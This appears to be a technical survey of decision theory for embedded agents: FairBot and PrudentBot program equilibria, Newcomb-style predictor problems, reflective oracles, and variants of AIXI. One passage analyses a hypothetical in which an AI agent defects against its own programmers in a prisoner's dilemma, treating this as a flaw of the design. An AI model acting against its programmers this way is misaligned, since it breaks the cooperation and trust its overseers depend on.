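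Two selfish players would have different utility functions in their code, because each wants only its own payoff. A proof that they choose alike would have to use the symmetry of the game, for instance by showing that every step in one player's search matches a step in the other's with the players' roles swapped. That argument may fail if the payoffs are even slightly asymmetric.

### A constant program with the same output

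Let const() be the program that always returns C. If the agent cooperates, agent() = const() is true, but the agent cannot prove this before it chooses. Peano arithmetic immediately proves const() = C, so a proof of agent() = const() would also show that the agent does not defect. The chicken rule implicit in its search would then make it defect, so the theory would have proved a false statement, which is impossible if the theory is sound.

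*Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* points out that the agent can prove its action equals one of the constants, here C or D, but not which one. The agent can, however, prove "agent() = other()" when other() is a genuine copy. This equation leaves open what both programs return, so the agent can use it whether it assumes that it plays C or that it plays D.

Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, makes the same distinction for the prisoner's dilemma. The agent should be unable to find a proof of "agent() = C" but able to prove "agent() = C implies other() = C", since cooperation depends on it. He enforces this with a chicken rule that needs no oracle. Before choosing, the agent searches proofs up to a fixed length and acts against any prediction of its own action that it finds. If the honest proofs have length L, the search must cover proofs slightly longer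 than 2L, so that the agent can combine an honest proof with a spurious one and trigger the rule.

Against const() in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent proves that it gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it defects, and its output then differs from const()'s. An agent that cooperated because the two outputs happened to be the same would get 2 instead of 3.

### Cooperation by proof

Two programs can depend on each other without being equivalent. Economists and computer scientists have studied this in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

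In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of such a program cooperate with each other, and they never cooperate with a defector. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one program makes the other defect even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

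Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it and otherwise defects. It is hard to see at first what two FairBots will do, because each waits for a proof about the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Slepnev first proved that they cooperate. In the version that Barasz and colleagues give for two differently written FairBots, A stands for "the first cooperates" and B for "the second cooperates":

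1. By the code of the second FairBot, if Peano arithmetic proves A, then B is true. By the code of the first, if it proves B, then A is true.
2. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A and B". Then it proves each of them separately, so by line 1 both are true.
3. Line 2 shows, within Peano arithmetic, that □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

Both FairBots find their proofs and cooperate. This outcome depends on each acting on a proof of cooperation. By the same argument, two programs that defected only on a proof of the other's defection would both defect.

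The proof doesn't assume that the FairBots are identical. They can be written in different programming languages and even use different theories, as long as both theories share a core in which the argument works. If the theory is sound, no opponent can defect against a FairBot that cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the result as an equilibrium. A player who replaced its FairBot with a program that defects would lose the other's cooperation and get a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

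#### Demski's agent against FairBot

A proof-based agent that isn't a FairBot can also cooperate with one. Let other() be a FairBot that cooperates exactly if Peano arithmetic proves agent() = C. Suppose agent() = C. Peano arithmetic can show that it proves the result of every finite run, so a proof of agent() = C exists, FairBot cooperates and the payoff is 2. If agent() = D, the payoff is 1 or 3, so the lower bound is 1.

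The agent cannot prove that defecting brings 3. If it did, it would defect, and FairBot would have to cooperate because of a proof of the false statement that the agent cooperates. So the agent compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. FairBot can find the record of the agent's run, so it cooperates too. This calculation suits an agent that searches for lower bounds, since Peano arithmetic alone cannot prove that defecting brings exactly 1. To prove that, Peano arithmetic would have to rule out that it proves both agent() = C and agent() = D, and so prove its own consistency.

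#### Programs that cooperate too easily

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and illustrate why with a facetious example. A person with a cold can stay home or go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

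PrudentBot, which improves on FairBot, cooperates if two conditions hold. Peano arithmetic must prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that it is consistent must prove that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot needs the added axiom because FairBot defects against such a program only if there is no proof that the program cooperates, and an inconsistent theory would contain such a proof. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates.

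FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, meaning their actions depend only on what theories like Peano arithmetic can prove about an opponent's behavior. Barasz and colleagues, who named this class, show that a modal agent provably treats two opponents alike if Peano arithmetic proves that both behave the same way against everyone. Programs that compare source code don't have this property. JustBot, for example, cooperates with exactly those opponents that provably cooperate with FairBot, so its output always matches FairBot's. But an opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can defect against JustBot while JustBot cooperates. Provably equivalent programs are therefore guaranteed equal treatment only when the world responds to nothing but their outputs.

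Modal agents also fail against opponents that are too slow or too complicated for them. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of FairBot variants that rely on theories increasingly stronger than Peano arithmetic. Any modal agent that defects against an opponent that always defects fails to reach mutual cooperation with any variant past some point in the series.

### When the agent can simulate its predictor

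The argument that Demski's agent cooperates with FairBot works only if FairBot searches far enough to find a proof of the agent's choice. A predictor with less computing power than the agent may be unable to search that far. Gary Drescher, the author of *Good and Real*, described a version of Newcomb's problem with such a predictor, and Slepnev posted it in 2011 as "Agent simulates predictor".

The predictor reasons briefly about the agent and fills the opaque box if it concludes that the agent will take only that box. The agent has enough time to run the predictor in full. It proves whether the box is full and takes both boxes, since that brings 1,000 more in either case. The predictor can foresee this without a long simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets 1,000. With a shorter time limit, the agent might have been unable to prove what the predictor did without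 reasoning about its own action, and it could have got 1,000,000.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions using Peano arithmetic (PA) and the stronger set theory ZFC, which proves that PA is sound. One player can search only proofs up to length N, while the other can search without limit.

| Agent's search | Predictor's search | Boxes taken | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
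| ZFC, up to length N | PA, unlimited | opaque only | 1,000,000 |
| PA, unlimited | ZFC, up to length N | both | 1,000 |

In the first row, the agent's theory, ZFC, proves that the predictor's theory, PA, is sound. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly if PA proves that it does, so the agent can prove that taking one box brings 1,000,000. The agent is too limited to follow the predictor's endless search. In the second row, the agent can use PA to follow the predictor's finite search to its end, and it finds that taking both boxes pays best whatever the result. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes, so the predictor predicts that it will.

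A commenter observed that the agent in the second row cannot prove that the predictor's theory is consistent, which might justify taking both boxes. He still found it worrying that the agent's theory proves that taking one box brings 0 and doesn't prove that it brings 1,000,000. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* reproduces the failure with more powerful searches on both sides, which suggests that the mismatch between the players causes it, rather than the particular limit.

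#### When predicting well is a disadvantage

The number game in which a person writes 9 and a superior predictor has to settle for 1 has the same structure. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces it to a choice between 1 and 2, where both players get nothing if the numbers add up to more than 3. Suppose the second player guesses the first player's number correctly with probability p and gives the best reply to its guess. The first player is certain to get 1 if she writes 1. If she writes 2, she gets 2 when the second player guesses correctly and nothing otherwise, an average of 2p. She should therefore write 2 whenever p is above 1/2, so the second player's skill at prediction can hurt it even when that skill is far from perfect.

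Commenters compared this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A rock on the accelerator beats any intelligent driver because it cannot respond. An agent that simulates its predictor turns the predictor into something like that rock.

#### Deciding before the simulation ends

Nesov proposed a repair in which the predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box and otherwise assumes that it takes both. The agent follows a further chicken rule: if it proves within a small number of steps that the predictor expects one box, it takes both. The predictor would then have proved a falsehood, which is impossible in a sound theory, so the agent cannot learn the prediction that early. The agent may still prove in time that taking one box implies a prediction of one box, act on this, and stop before simulating anything. Its behavior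 might then be simple enough for the predictor to analyze.

Wei Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat in this way. Nesov had no procedure for deciding this. He suggested that an agent might want to keep all sorts of facts unpredictable unless it makes an assumption about its own action, since this is plausibly what it means to control a fact. He listed proving formally that the repair works as an open problem.

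Identifying the predictor is even harder for Demski's agent, which sums over all programs and has no list of opponents. The universal prior contains many predictors that run for less time than the agent. With a longer time limit, the agent knows more about most programs, but it can also work out more of these predictions in advance and so lose its influence over them.

### Near-copies

An opponent can closely resemble the agent without being equivalent to it. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that takes the agent's action 90% of the time and the opposite action 10% of the time. Cooperating then yields 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · 0 = 1.8 on average, and defecting yields 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 3 = 1.2. Cooperation is better whenever the opponent matches the agent's action more than 75% of the time. A test that checks only whether two programs are provably equivalent seems to lose this information.

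If the mismatch is due to chance, Demski's design can handle it. Suppose ten programs of equal length represent the possible results of a random draw. In nine of them the opponent is a copy of the agent, and in the tenth it is a program that returns the opposite of the agent's action. In each case, the theory can prove exactly how the opponent's action is linked to the agent's. If each program has a weight of 1, the bounds are 9 · 2 + 0 = 18 for cooperating and 9 · 1 + 3 = 12 for defecting, the same ratio as 1.8 to 1.2.

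The objection is stronger when nothing is random. Suppose the opponent has the agent's code but searches proofs in a different order. The two might agree in nine decisions out of ten, but the agent has no proof either way for the current decision. Its bounds are therefore 0 and 1, as they would be against an unrelated program, and it defects. A small change in the time limit can have the same effect, because the agent treats even an equivalent program as unrelated if the shortest proof of equivalence takes one step more than the limit allows.

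FairBot avoids part of this problem, because it cooperates with programs quite different from itself if it can prove that they cooperate with it. Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot needs no proofs. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) explains, it cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. If two of them meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright, and every program above it in the chain then cooperates too. With ε = 0.05, the chain has 20 programs on average. The drawback is that εGroundedFairBot then also cooperates one time in 20 with a program that always defects.

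Simulation works even if the opponent's code is hard to interpret, but the program must identify its opponent and supply its own code. FairBot also needs this kind of boundary, which Demski removed. However, an agent that searches for bounds on V can benefit when a program elsewhere in the sum behaves like a FairBot.

Another option is to change what the agent supposes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, like Kocurek, suggests that an agent could suppose it is a certain kind of agent. In Schwarz's version, this is the kind who chooses a given action. The supposition would then have implications for similar agents as well as exact copies. But the agent would need to know how strongly being of that kind bears on what each similar program does, and proofs don't supply such degrees. A logical inductor could supply them, but its beliefs about untaken actions bring their own problems. Later proposals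 measure similarity by how well two programs compress together.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case where the gap would matter in practice. An artificial agent may face a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know how it works and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If they cooperate when they expect cooperation and defect otherwise, the agent again averages 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. Demski's agent could obtain a bound above 0 for cooperating only by deriving the programmers' prediction from a program that simulates their brains, and such a proof is far beyond any feasible search. So it would defect, and programmers who understood its design would expect it to.

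## Including the agent among the programs it considers

A universe that contains an agent must carry out the agent's calculation. If no program in the agent's prior can do this, the agent gives no weight to the universe it lives in. This is true of AIXI. Demski's agent does give weight to universes that contain it, but it can work out very little about most of them.

### How far AIXI is from its environments

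AIXI's environments are all lower semicomputable, so a program can approximate their probabilities from below. For a limit-computable function, a program can print an endless series of guesses that approach the right value, but the guesses may rise and fall, and nobody can tell how close the latest one is. For example, whether a given program stops is limit computable, because one can guess "no", run the program, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once, but as long as it is "no", it might still change.

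To predict a symbol, Solomonoff's predictor divides the weight of the programs that fit the past and output that symbol next by the weight of all the programs that fit the past. Approximations of both weights rise over time, so their ratio can rise or fall. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) notes that these predictions are in general only limit computable.

AIXI must also pick the best action. If two actions have exactly the same value, the one that looks better may keep changing forever as the approximations continue, so a guess at AIXI's action might never settle. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that AIXI is not limit computable. However, for any margin ε, some limit-computable agent comes within ε of AIXI's expected reward, since it can ignore small differences between actions. According to Wyeth and Hutter, computing AIXI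 exactly may be as hard as problems at a level of difficulty called Δ⁰₃. Computing a function at this level can require an oracle that decides whether machines with their own halting oracle will halt.

### An ordinary program and a halting oracle

Demski's agent spends a fixed number of steps searching for proofs and then returns an action, so it is an ordinary program. The prior covers all programs, including those that simulate a planet with this agent on it. AIXItl is also computable, but it excludes itself by limiting the programs it considers, whereas Demski limits only the search for proofs.

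The agent cannot find out what happens in such a universe by running it. If its search takes a million steps, a step-by-step simulation needs at least a million steps to reach the agent's choice, and more to reach the consequences. The agent would run out of time before its simulated copy had chosen. It needs to prove what happens without simulating every step of the search, as in Newcomb's problem.

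Slepnev's halting-oracle agent has no time limit, but the oracle takes it out of the class of ordinary programs. Suppose an ordinary program h could do the oracle's work and determine whether any given program stops. Someone could then write a program that contains its own source code and does the opposite of what h predicts:

```
d():
    if h(d) = "stops": run forever
    otherwise: stop
```

If h returns "stops", d runs forever, and if h returns anything else, d stops. Either way h is wrong, so no ordinary program can replace the oracle, and no universe that an ordinary program computes can contain an agent that uses the oracle to answer every such question.

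One could let the world programs use the oracle too. The agent would then have to know which of these stronger programs stop, but its oracle covers only ordinary ones. The argument about d still works when both h and d may consult the oracle. A stronger oracle leads to the same problem one level higher. Kusum states the corresponding result for prediction: whatever deterministic oracle one adds, the best predictor for the enlarged class is not computable with that oracle.

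### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this endless series of oracles by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. Their machines can toss coins and call an oracle O, which answers questions about machines that call O themselves. A question consists of a machine T, an input x and a rational number p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call an oracle reflective if it meets two conditions:

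$$P(T^O(x)=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$P(T^O(x)=0)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=0$$

If neither condition applies, the oracle may answer 0 or 1, or choose between them at random. For a machine that always halts with output 0 or 1, neither condition applies only when p is exactly the probability that the machine outputs 1.

A machine can ask the oracle whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

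- If q is below 1/2, the machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer 1, so q would be 1.
- If q is above 1/2, the machine outputs 0 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer 0, so q would be 0.
- If q is 1/2, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle is then free to randomize, so there is no contradiction.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question with a fair coin toss. A deterministic oracle would have a q of 0 or 1, and neither value works. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, q would have to be 0.7.

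For a machine that repeats the oracle's answer, 0, 1/2 and 1 are all consistent values of q. Reflective oracles can therefore differ, and the theorems about them assume that all machines share the same oracle.

#### Machines that never halt

Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0 for thresholds above 0.8. Kusum uses a stricter definition, which requires the oracle to switch from 1 to 0 at a single point, such as 0.6. Another machine can find this point to any precision by querying the oracle at 1/2, then 3/4, then 5/8 and so on. It can treat the original machine as if it output 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The oracle thus divides the missing probability of 0.3 between the two outputs.

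This freedom also prevents a reflective oracle from serving as a halting oracle. Take a machine that runs some program and outputs 1 if the program stops. The oracle must answer 1 if the program stops but may answer 0 or 1 if it runs forever, so an answer of 1 doesn't show whether the program stops. Leike and colleagues prove that no other method of querying the oracle can decide halting for every program with every reflective oracle.

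#### Approximating the oracle

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that reflective oracles exist, but their proof gives no way to find one. Leike and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates one. At stage k, it considers only the first k questions and assigns each answer a probability that is a multiple of 2^(−k). It runs the machines those questions are about for k steps with these answers and checks that no answer violates the two conditions. If the answers pass, the algorithm refines them for stage k + 1. If no refinement passes, it goes back and tries different answers.

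Each stage has only finitely many candidates, and at least one path through them never fails, because a reflective oracle exists. The algorithm therefore returns to each stage only finitely often and eventually settles on each answer. Nobody can tell when an answer is final, so the resulting oracle is limit computable but not computable.

### Reflective versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Someone could defeat Solomonoff's predictor by building an environment that calculates its prediction and outputs whichever bit it considers less likely. Such an environment lies outside the predictor's class. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, design a predictor whose class includes environments of this kind. Its hypotheses are machines that read the bits so far, may call a reflective oracle, and output the next bit. The predictor works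 as follows:

1. It picks a machine at random, with a preference for short ones, and uses the oracle to make sure the machine always halts.
2. It calculates the probability that the machine would have produced the bits so far. It keeps the machine with that probability and otherwise returns to step 1.
3. It runs the machine and outputs the next bit.

Step 2 takes the place of Bayesian updating, because a machine that gave the record a probability of 1/4 is kept twice as often as one that gave it 1/8. The whole procedure is itself a machine with access to the oracle, so a hypothesis can call it. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor prove that the procedure's predictions converge to the true probabilities in every environment that a machine with the oracle can compute. The solution for the hostile environment gives both bits probability 1/2.

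Kusum gives an example of what a predictor gains by belonging to its own class. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn the rule for even bits, although a normalized version learns it. In the reflective class, one hypothesis repeats the previous bit at even positions and uses the predictor's own forecasts at odd ones. If the predictor kept missing the rule, this hypothesis would outperform it by an unlimited margin. But the predictor can never do worse than a hypothesis in its class by more than a fixed amount, so it must learn the rule.

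Reflective AIXI considers environments that read actions, print percepts and may call the oracle. It also uses the oracle to compare actions. If going left is worth 0.7 and going right 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. The oracle answers 1, so the agent goes left. If both actions have the same value, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but either action is then optimal. Ties can keep guesses about AIXI's action changing forever, but reflective AIXI never needs to settle them.

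| Design | What it considers | What computes the design | Does its class include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | lower semicomputable environments | no program, even in the limit | no |
| Demski's agent | all programs | an ordinary program | yes |
| Agent with a halting oracle | ordinary programs | a machine with a halting oracle | no |
| Reflective AIXI | machines with a reflective oracle | a machine with the same oracle | yes |

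### The grain of truth problem

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game will come close to such an equilibrium if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, respond optimally to those beliefs, and start with priors that give some weight to the strategies the others actually use. This weight is called a grain of truth. It is hard to guarantee because the other players are also responding optimally to their own beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that class.

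Leike and colleagues describe a small class of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the class. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside it. Before 2016, researchers knew only small examples of such classes, and several theorems showed that certain attractive properties cannot all hold at once.

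Leike and colleagues prove that a weighted mixture of all environments in the reflective class also belongs to the class, and that every environment in the class has an optimal policy that a machine with the oracle can carry out. A Bayesian agent over this class is therefore a machine with the oracle, and some of the environments it considers contain Bayesian agents just like it. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many actions and percepts, and a computable discount on future rewards.

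#### Agents that don't know the game

Even with a grain of truth, agents may play badly if they do not know what game they are in. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, but could win all of them by always showing heads. The second could also win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Leike and colleagues construct priors under which neither player ever changes strategy. These priors are similar to the bad prior that keeps AIXI following a fixed policy.

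Thompson sampling avoids this trap. An agent that uses it picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. This makes it try actions that a Bayesian agent might avoid forever. If every player uses Thompson sampling, for any ε, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best response approaches 1. The result covers every computable game, and with the limit-computable oracle the agents are limit computable too. The agents may still have wrong beliefs about situations that never arise, since they get no evidence about those situations.

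#### The 2025 extension

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, return to the case that Kalai and Lehrer studied, in which the players know the game and respond optimally without Thompson sampling. The 2016 paper claimed that its methods covered this case but did not construct the necessary class of strategies or prove the claim. It also said that every player must know the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. Leike and Taylor are coauthors of both papers.

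Wyeth and colleagues construct a class that contains every computable strategy. One strategy in the class, ζ, gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any given member gives it. The fraction depends on the member but not on how long the game has run. A player who uses ζ to predict an unknown opponent will therefore learn to predict it if it is in the class. In a computable, infinitely repeated game, players who predict this way and respond optimally almost certainly come to play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

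The theorem assumes that all players see one another's moves, know their own payoffs, and hold independent beliefs about each opponent. It also assumes that they share one reflective oracle, which builds in some of the coordination they would otherwise have to learn, at least in one-shot games. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that for each Nash equilibrium of such a game, there is an oracle that makes the players follow it. If two drivers must choose the same side of the road, for example, one oracle makes both choose the left and another makes both choose the right.

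Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agents, because a randomized program can approximate it ever more closely. They admit that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would handle self-improvement. In the talk on their paper, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor point out that the real world contains no reflective oracles. Real systems that predict other predictors will need to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts, which is the subject of logical induction.

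### A reflective agent and its copy

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano want to model other players as ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds. Their world program W() calls the agent's program A() and may call other agents in the same way. To choose an action, the agent also needs a program W_A(a), which returns what would happen if its action were a. The only formal condition is that W() = W_A(A()). In practice, they replace the agent's output with a and leave everything else unchanged, much as Drahflow suggested. This still treats the agent making the choice differently from the other players. Reflective AIXI does the same, since its environments take the action as an input and assign it no probability.

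Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, and let r be the probability that the copy cooperates. As for AIXI, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting 1 + 2r. To bring utilities into the range from 0 to 1, the agent divides both by 3. It then constructs a machine that outputs 1, for "cooperate", with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2r}{3}-\frac{1+2r}{3}+1\right)=\frac{1}{3}$$

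This is below 1/2 whatever r is, so every reflective oracle must return 0 and the agent must defect. The copy makes the same query and gets the same result, so each receives 1. This outcome follows from the general theorem that such agents play a Nash equilibrium, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of this game. A proof-based agent that proves it is equivalent to its opponent cooperates and receives 2.

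One might blame the randomness instead. Calls to the oracle are independent even when the question is the same, so two machines with identical code and input can give different outputs. Equivalence in the sense of Demski's design then fails, and an agent can infer only that its copy has the same probabilities. But that would be enough here. If both players cooperate with the same probability r, each receives on average

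$$2r^2+3r(1-r)+(1-r)^2=1+r$$

An agent that chose r for both of them would set it to 1 and cooperate. Reflective AIXI defects because it holds its copy's probability fixed while it varies its own action.

In repeated games, reflective agents can still cooperate for fear of retaliation. With the small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two Bayesian players either cooperate forever or eventually both defect for good, depending on their priors. They don't need to be copies of each other to cooperate this way, but fear of retaliation doesn't help them cooperate in a single round.

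The anvil problem also remains, because reflective AIXI plans its future actions as AIXI does. Universal agents with a joint prior, which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts, can represent a blow that changes their later choices.

Independent randomness can give reflective agents an advantage over Demski's. Suppose two copies of an agent receive no input, each must choose A or B, and each gets $10 if their choices differ. Two copies of Demski's agent always make the same choice and get nothing. For reflective agents, the game is equivalent to the machine that does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the copy were more likely to choose A, the agent would choose B with certainty, and so would the copy. The only consistent solution is for each to choose A or B with equal probability, which earns each $5 on average. If the world program gives them different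 inputs, as in Dai's coordination problem, Demski's agents can get $10 each.

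## Predicting one's own actions together with the environment

Reflective AIXI defects against its copy because its environments take the agent's action as an input and assign it no probability. Under a joint prior, actions and percepts still alternate, but each hypothesis assigns probabilities to whole histories, including the agent's actions. The agent's action is then evidence about which universe it lives in and, if that universe contains a copy of the agent, about what the copy does.

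### Joint AIXI

The most direct version applies Solomonoff's prior to the full sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Let h be the history so far, a the next action and e the percept that follows. Each hypothesis ν_i has a prior weight w_i and gives a probability to every history. The agent predicts:

$$\xi(e\mid ha)=\sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e\mid ha),\qquad w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi(ha)}$$

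Joint AIXI then plans as AIXI does, but with these predictions. AIXI updates the weight of a hypothesis only on percepts, whereas Joint AIXI also updates it on actions, because ν_i(ha) also includes the probability that the hypothesis assigned to each action.

Suppose the agent considers two universes equally probable.

| Universe | Chance that the agent goes left | Reward for left | Reward for right |
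|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Poor | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

AIXI ignores the second column. It expects 0.4 from going left and 0.5 from going right, so it goes right. For joint AIXI, going left would raise the probability of Rich to 0.9, for an expected reward of 0.72. Going right would lower it to 0.1, for an expected reward of 0.18. Joint AIXI therefore goes left, although going right gives 0.1 more reward in each universe.

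The agent can also fail to learn. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment whose percept is a single bit, always equal to the action the agent has just taken. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions of this bit never become reliable. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail in the same way on repeated even bits. AIXI avoids this problem because one of its hypotheses is the repeating environment, which predicts every percept correctly and so never loses weight.

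Normalizing the joint prior solves part of the problem. The agent divides its predictions for the next symbol by their total, which removes the possibility that the history ends there. It then learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. This shows that the original agent's missing probability had repeatedly gone, in substantial amounts, to its history ending rather than to the wrong bit. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but nobody has settled this.

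It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequences. No program can print them, but joint AIXI's own actions are not computable either, so it might still choose them. The proof treats the actions as if an adversary had picked them.

### Predicting later actions instead of planning them

Joint AIXI keeps AIXI's maximizations over future actions, so it still assumes that it will carry out its plans. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, dropped this assumption in 2023. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture of environments, ξ, and a separate mixture of policies, ζ, which predicts the agent's behavior from its past actions. The agent chooses:

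$$a=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

Q is the discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action a now and then behaves as ζ predicts.

If a reward of 1 lies behind three doors in a row, and ζ initially assigns probability 1/2 to the agent opening each door it reaches, then opening the first door is worth 1/4 and turning back is worth nothing. The agent therefore opens the first door, and it opens the next two for the same reason. These choices enter the history, and after enough trials ζ predicts that the agent will open every door. The value of opening the first door rises towards 1, the value AIXI would calculate by planning all three steps. Self-AIXI reaches it without searching through whole plans after every percept. When Catt and colleagues compared approximations of the two agents, Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in two.

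They also prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two conditions. The first is that the class of policies must include Self-AIXI's own policy. They give no such class, but later work has constructed one using reflective oracles. The second condition concerns the reward the agent would lose by behaving as ζ predicts instead of following the best plan. On average, this loss must not be much greater after the worst possible action than after the agent's usual actions. If the agent discounts each step by a factor of 0.9, the loss can be at most about 11% greater. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this condition holds except in exotic cases, but Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for mixtures based on Solomonoff's prior.

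#### Corrupted actions

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) combines one-step planning with a joint prior over machines that may call a reflective oracle, and calls the result self-reflective AIXI. Because the oracle puts the agent in the class of machines covered by the agent's prior, the standard convergence theorems apply to the agent's predictions of both actions and percepts.

Wyeth's example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. An approximation of AIXI would keep entering these rooms, each time planning to behave properly once inside. Self-reflective AIXI can learn from its record that its actions in such rooms are erratic, and stay out if the consequences are bad. A joint prior can therefore represent how hardware damage, such as from a falling anvil, affects the agent's later choices,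 which AIXI's formula leaves out. The agent still has to learn about the danger from cases it survives or from other evidence.

According to Wyeth, the agent learns to choose the best action when each choice has a small chance of turning into another action, and its choice makes no difference when it has no control at all. If a fault always swaps two actions, however, the agent selects the one it wants to happen, and the other one happens. Wyeth finds this acceptable because a decision theory should identify the action an agent would want if it were in control, but a robot with crossed wires would keep doing the wrong thing. An earlier design by Wyeth and Hutter recalculates which actions the agent intended and can compensate for such a fault.

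#### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its later actions may not begin a good plan because it doubts that it will carry the plan out. In an example that Wyeth credits to the forum user Diffractor, an agent that swims well wants to reach another island. After jumping into the water, it could swim or let itself sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0 and drowning is worth −10. If the agent assigns probability q to letting itself sink, the expected value of jumping is (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q, so it jumps only if q is below 1/11. Otherwise it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

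AIXI plans to jump and then swim, so it has no such doubts. But an agent that takes its later actions for granted cannot anticipate the effects of radiation. Wyeth suspects that the conflict is inherent.

He tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself behaves nearly optimally. The theorem assumed a deterministic environment and a prior that gave almost all its weight to the true environment combined with the agent's own policy. According to a note now on the post, the proof is broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions that its policy never takes.

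The island shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its actual policy, which is to stay, and assigns the other 1% to universes where it jumps and sinks. Only those universes are consistent with jumping, so the agent expects to drown if it jumps. It therefore stays, as it was almost certain it would. Raising the 99% to 99.9999% doesn't change its decision. Wyeth thinks specially chosen oracles might repair the theorem but doubts that it is true as stated. The warning was still on the post in May 2026.

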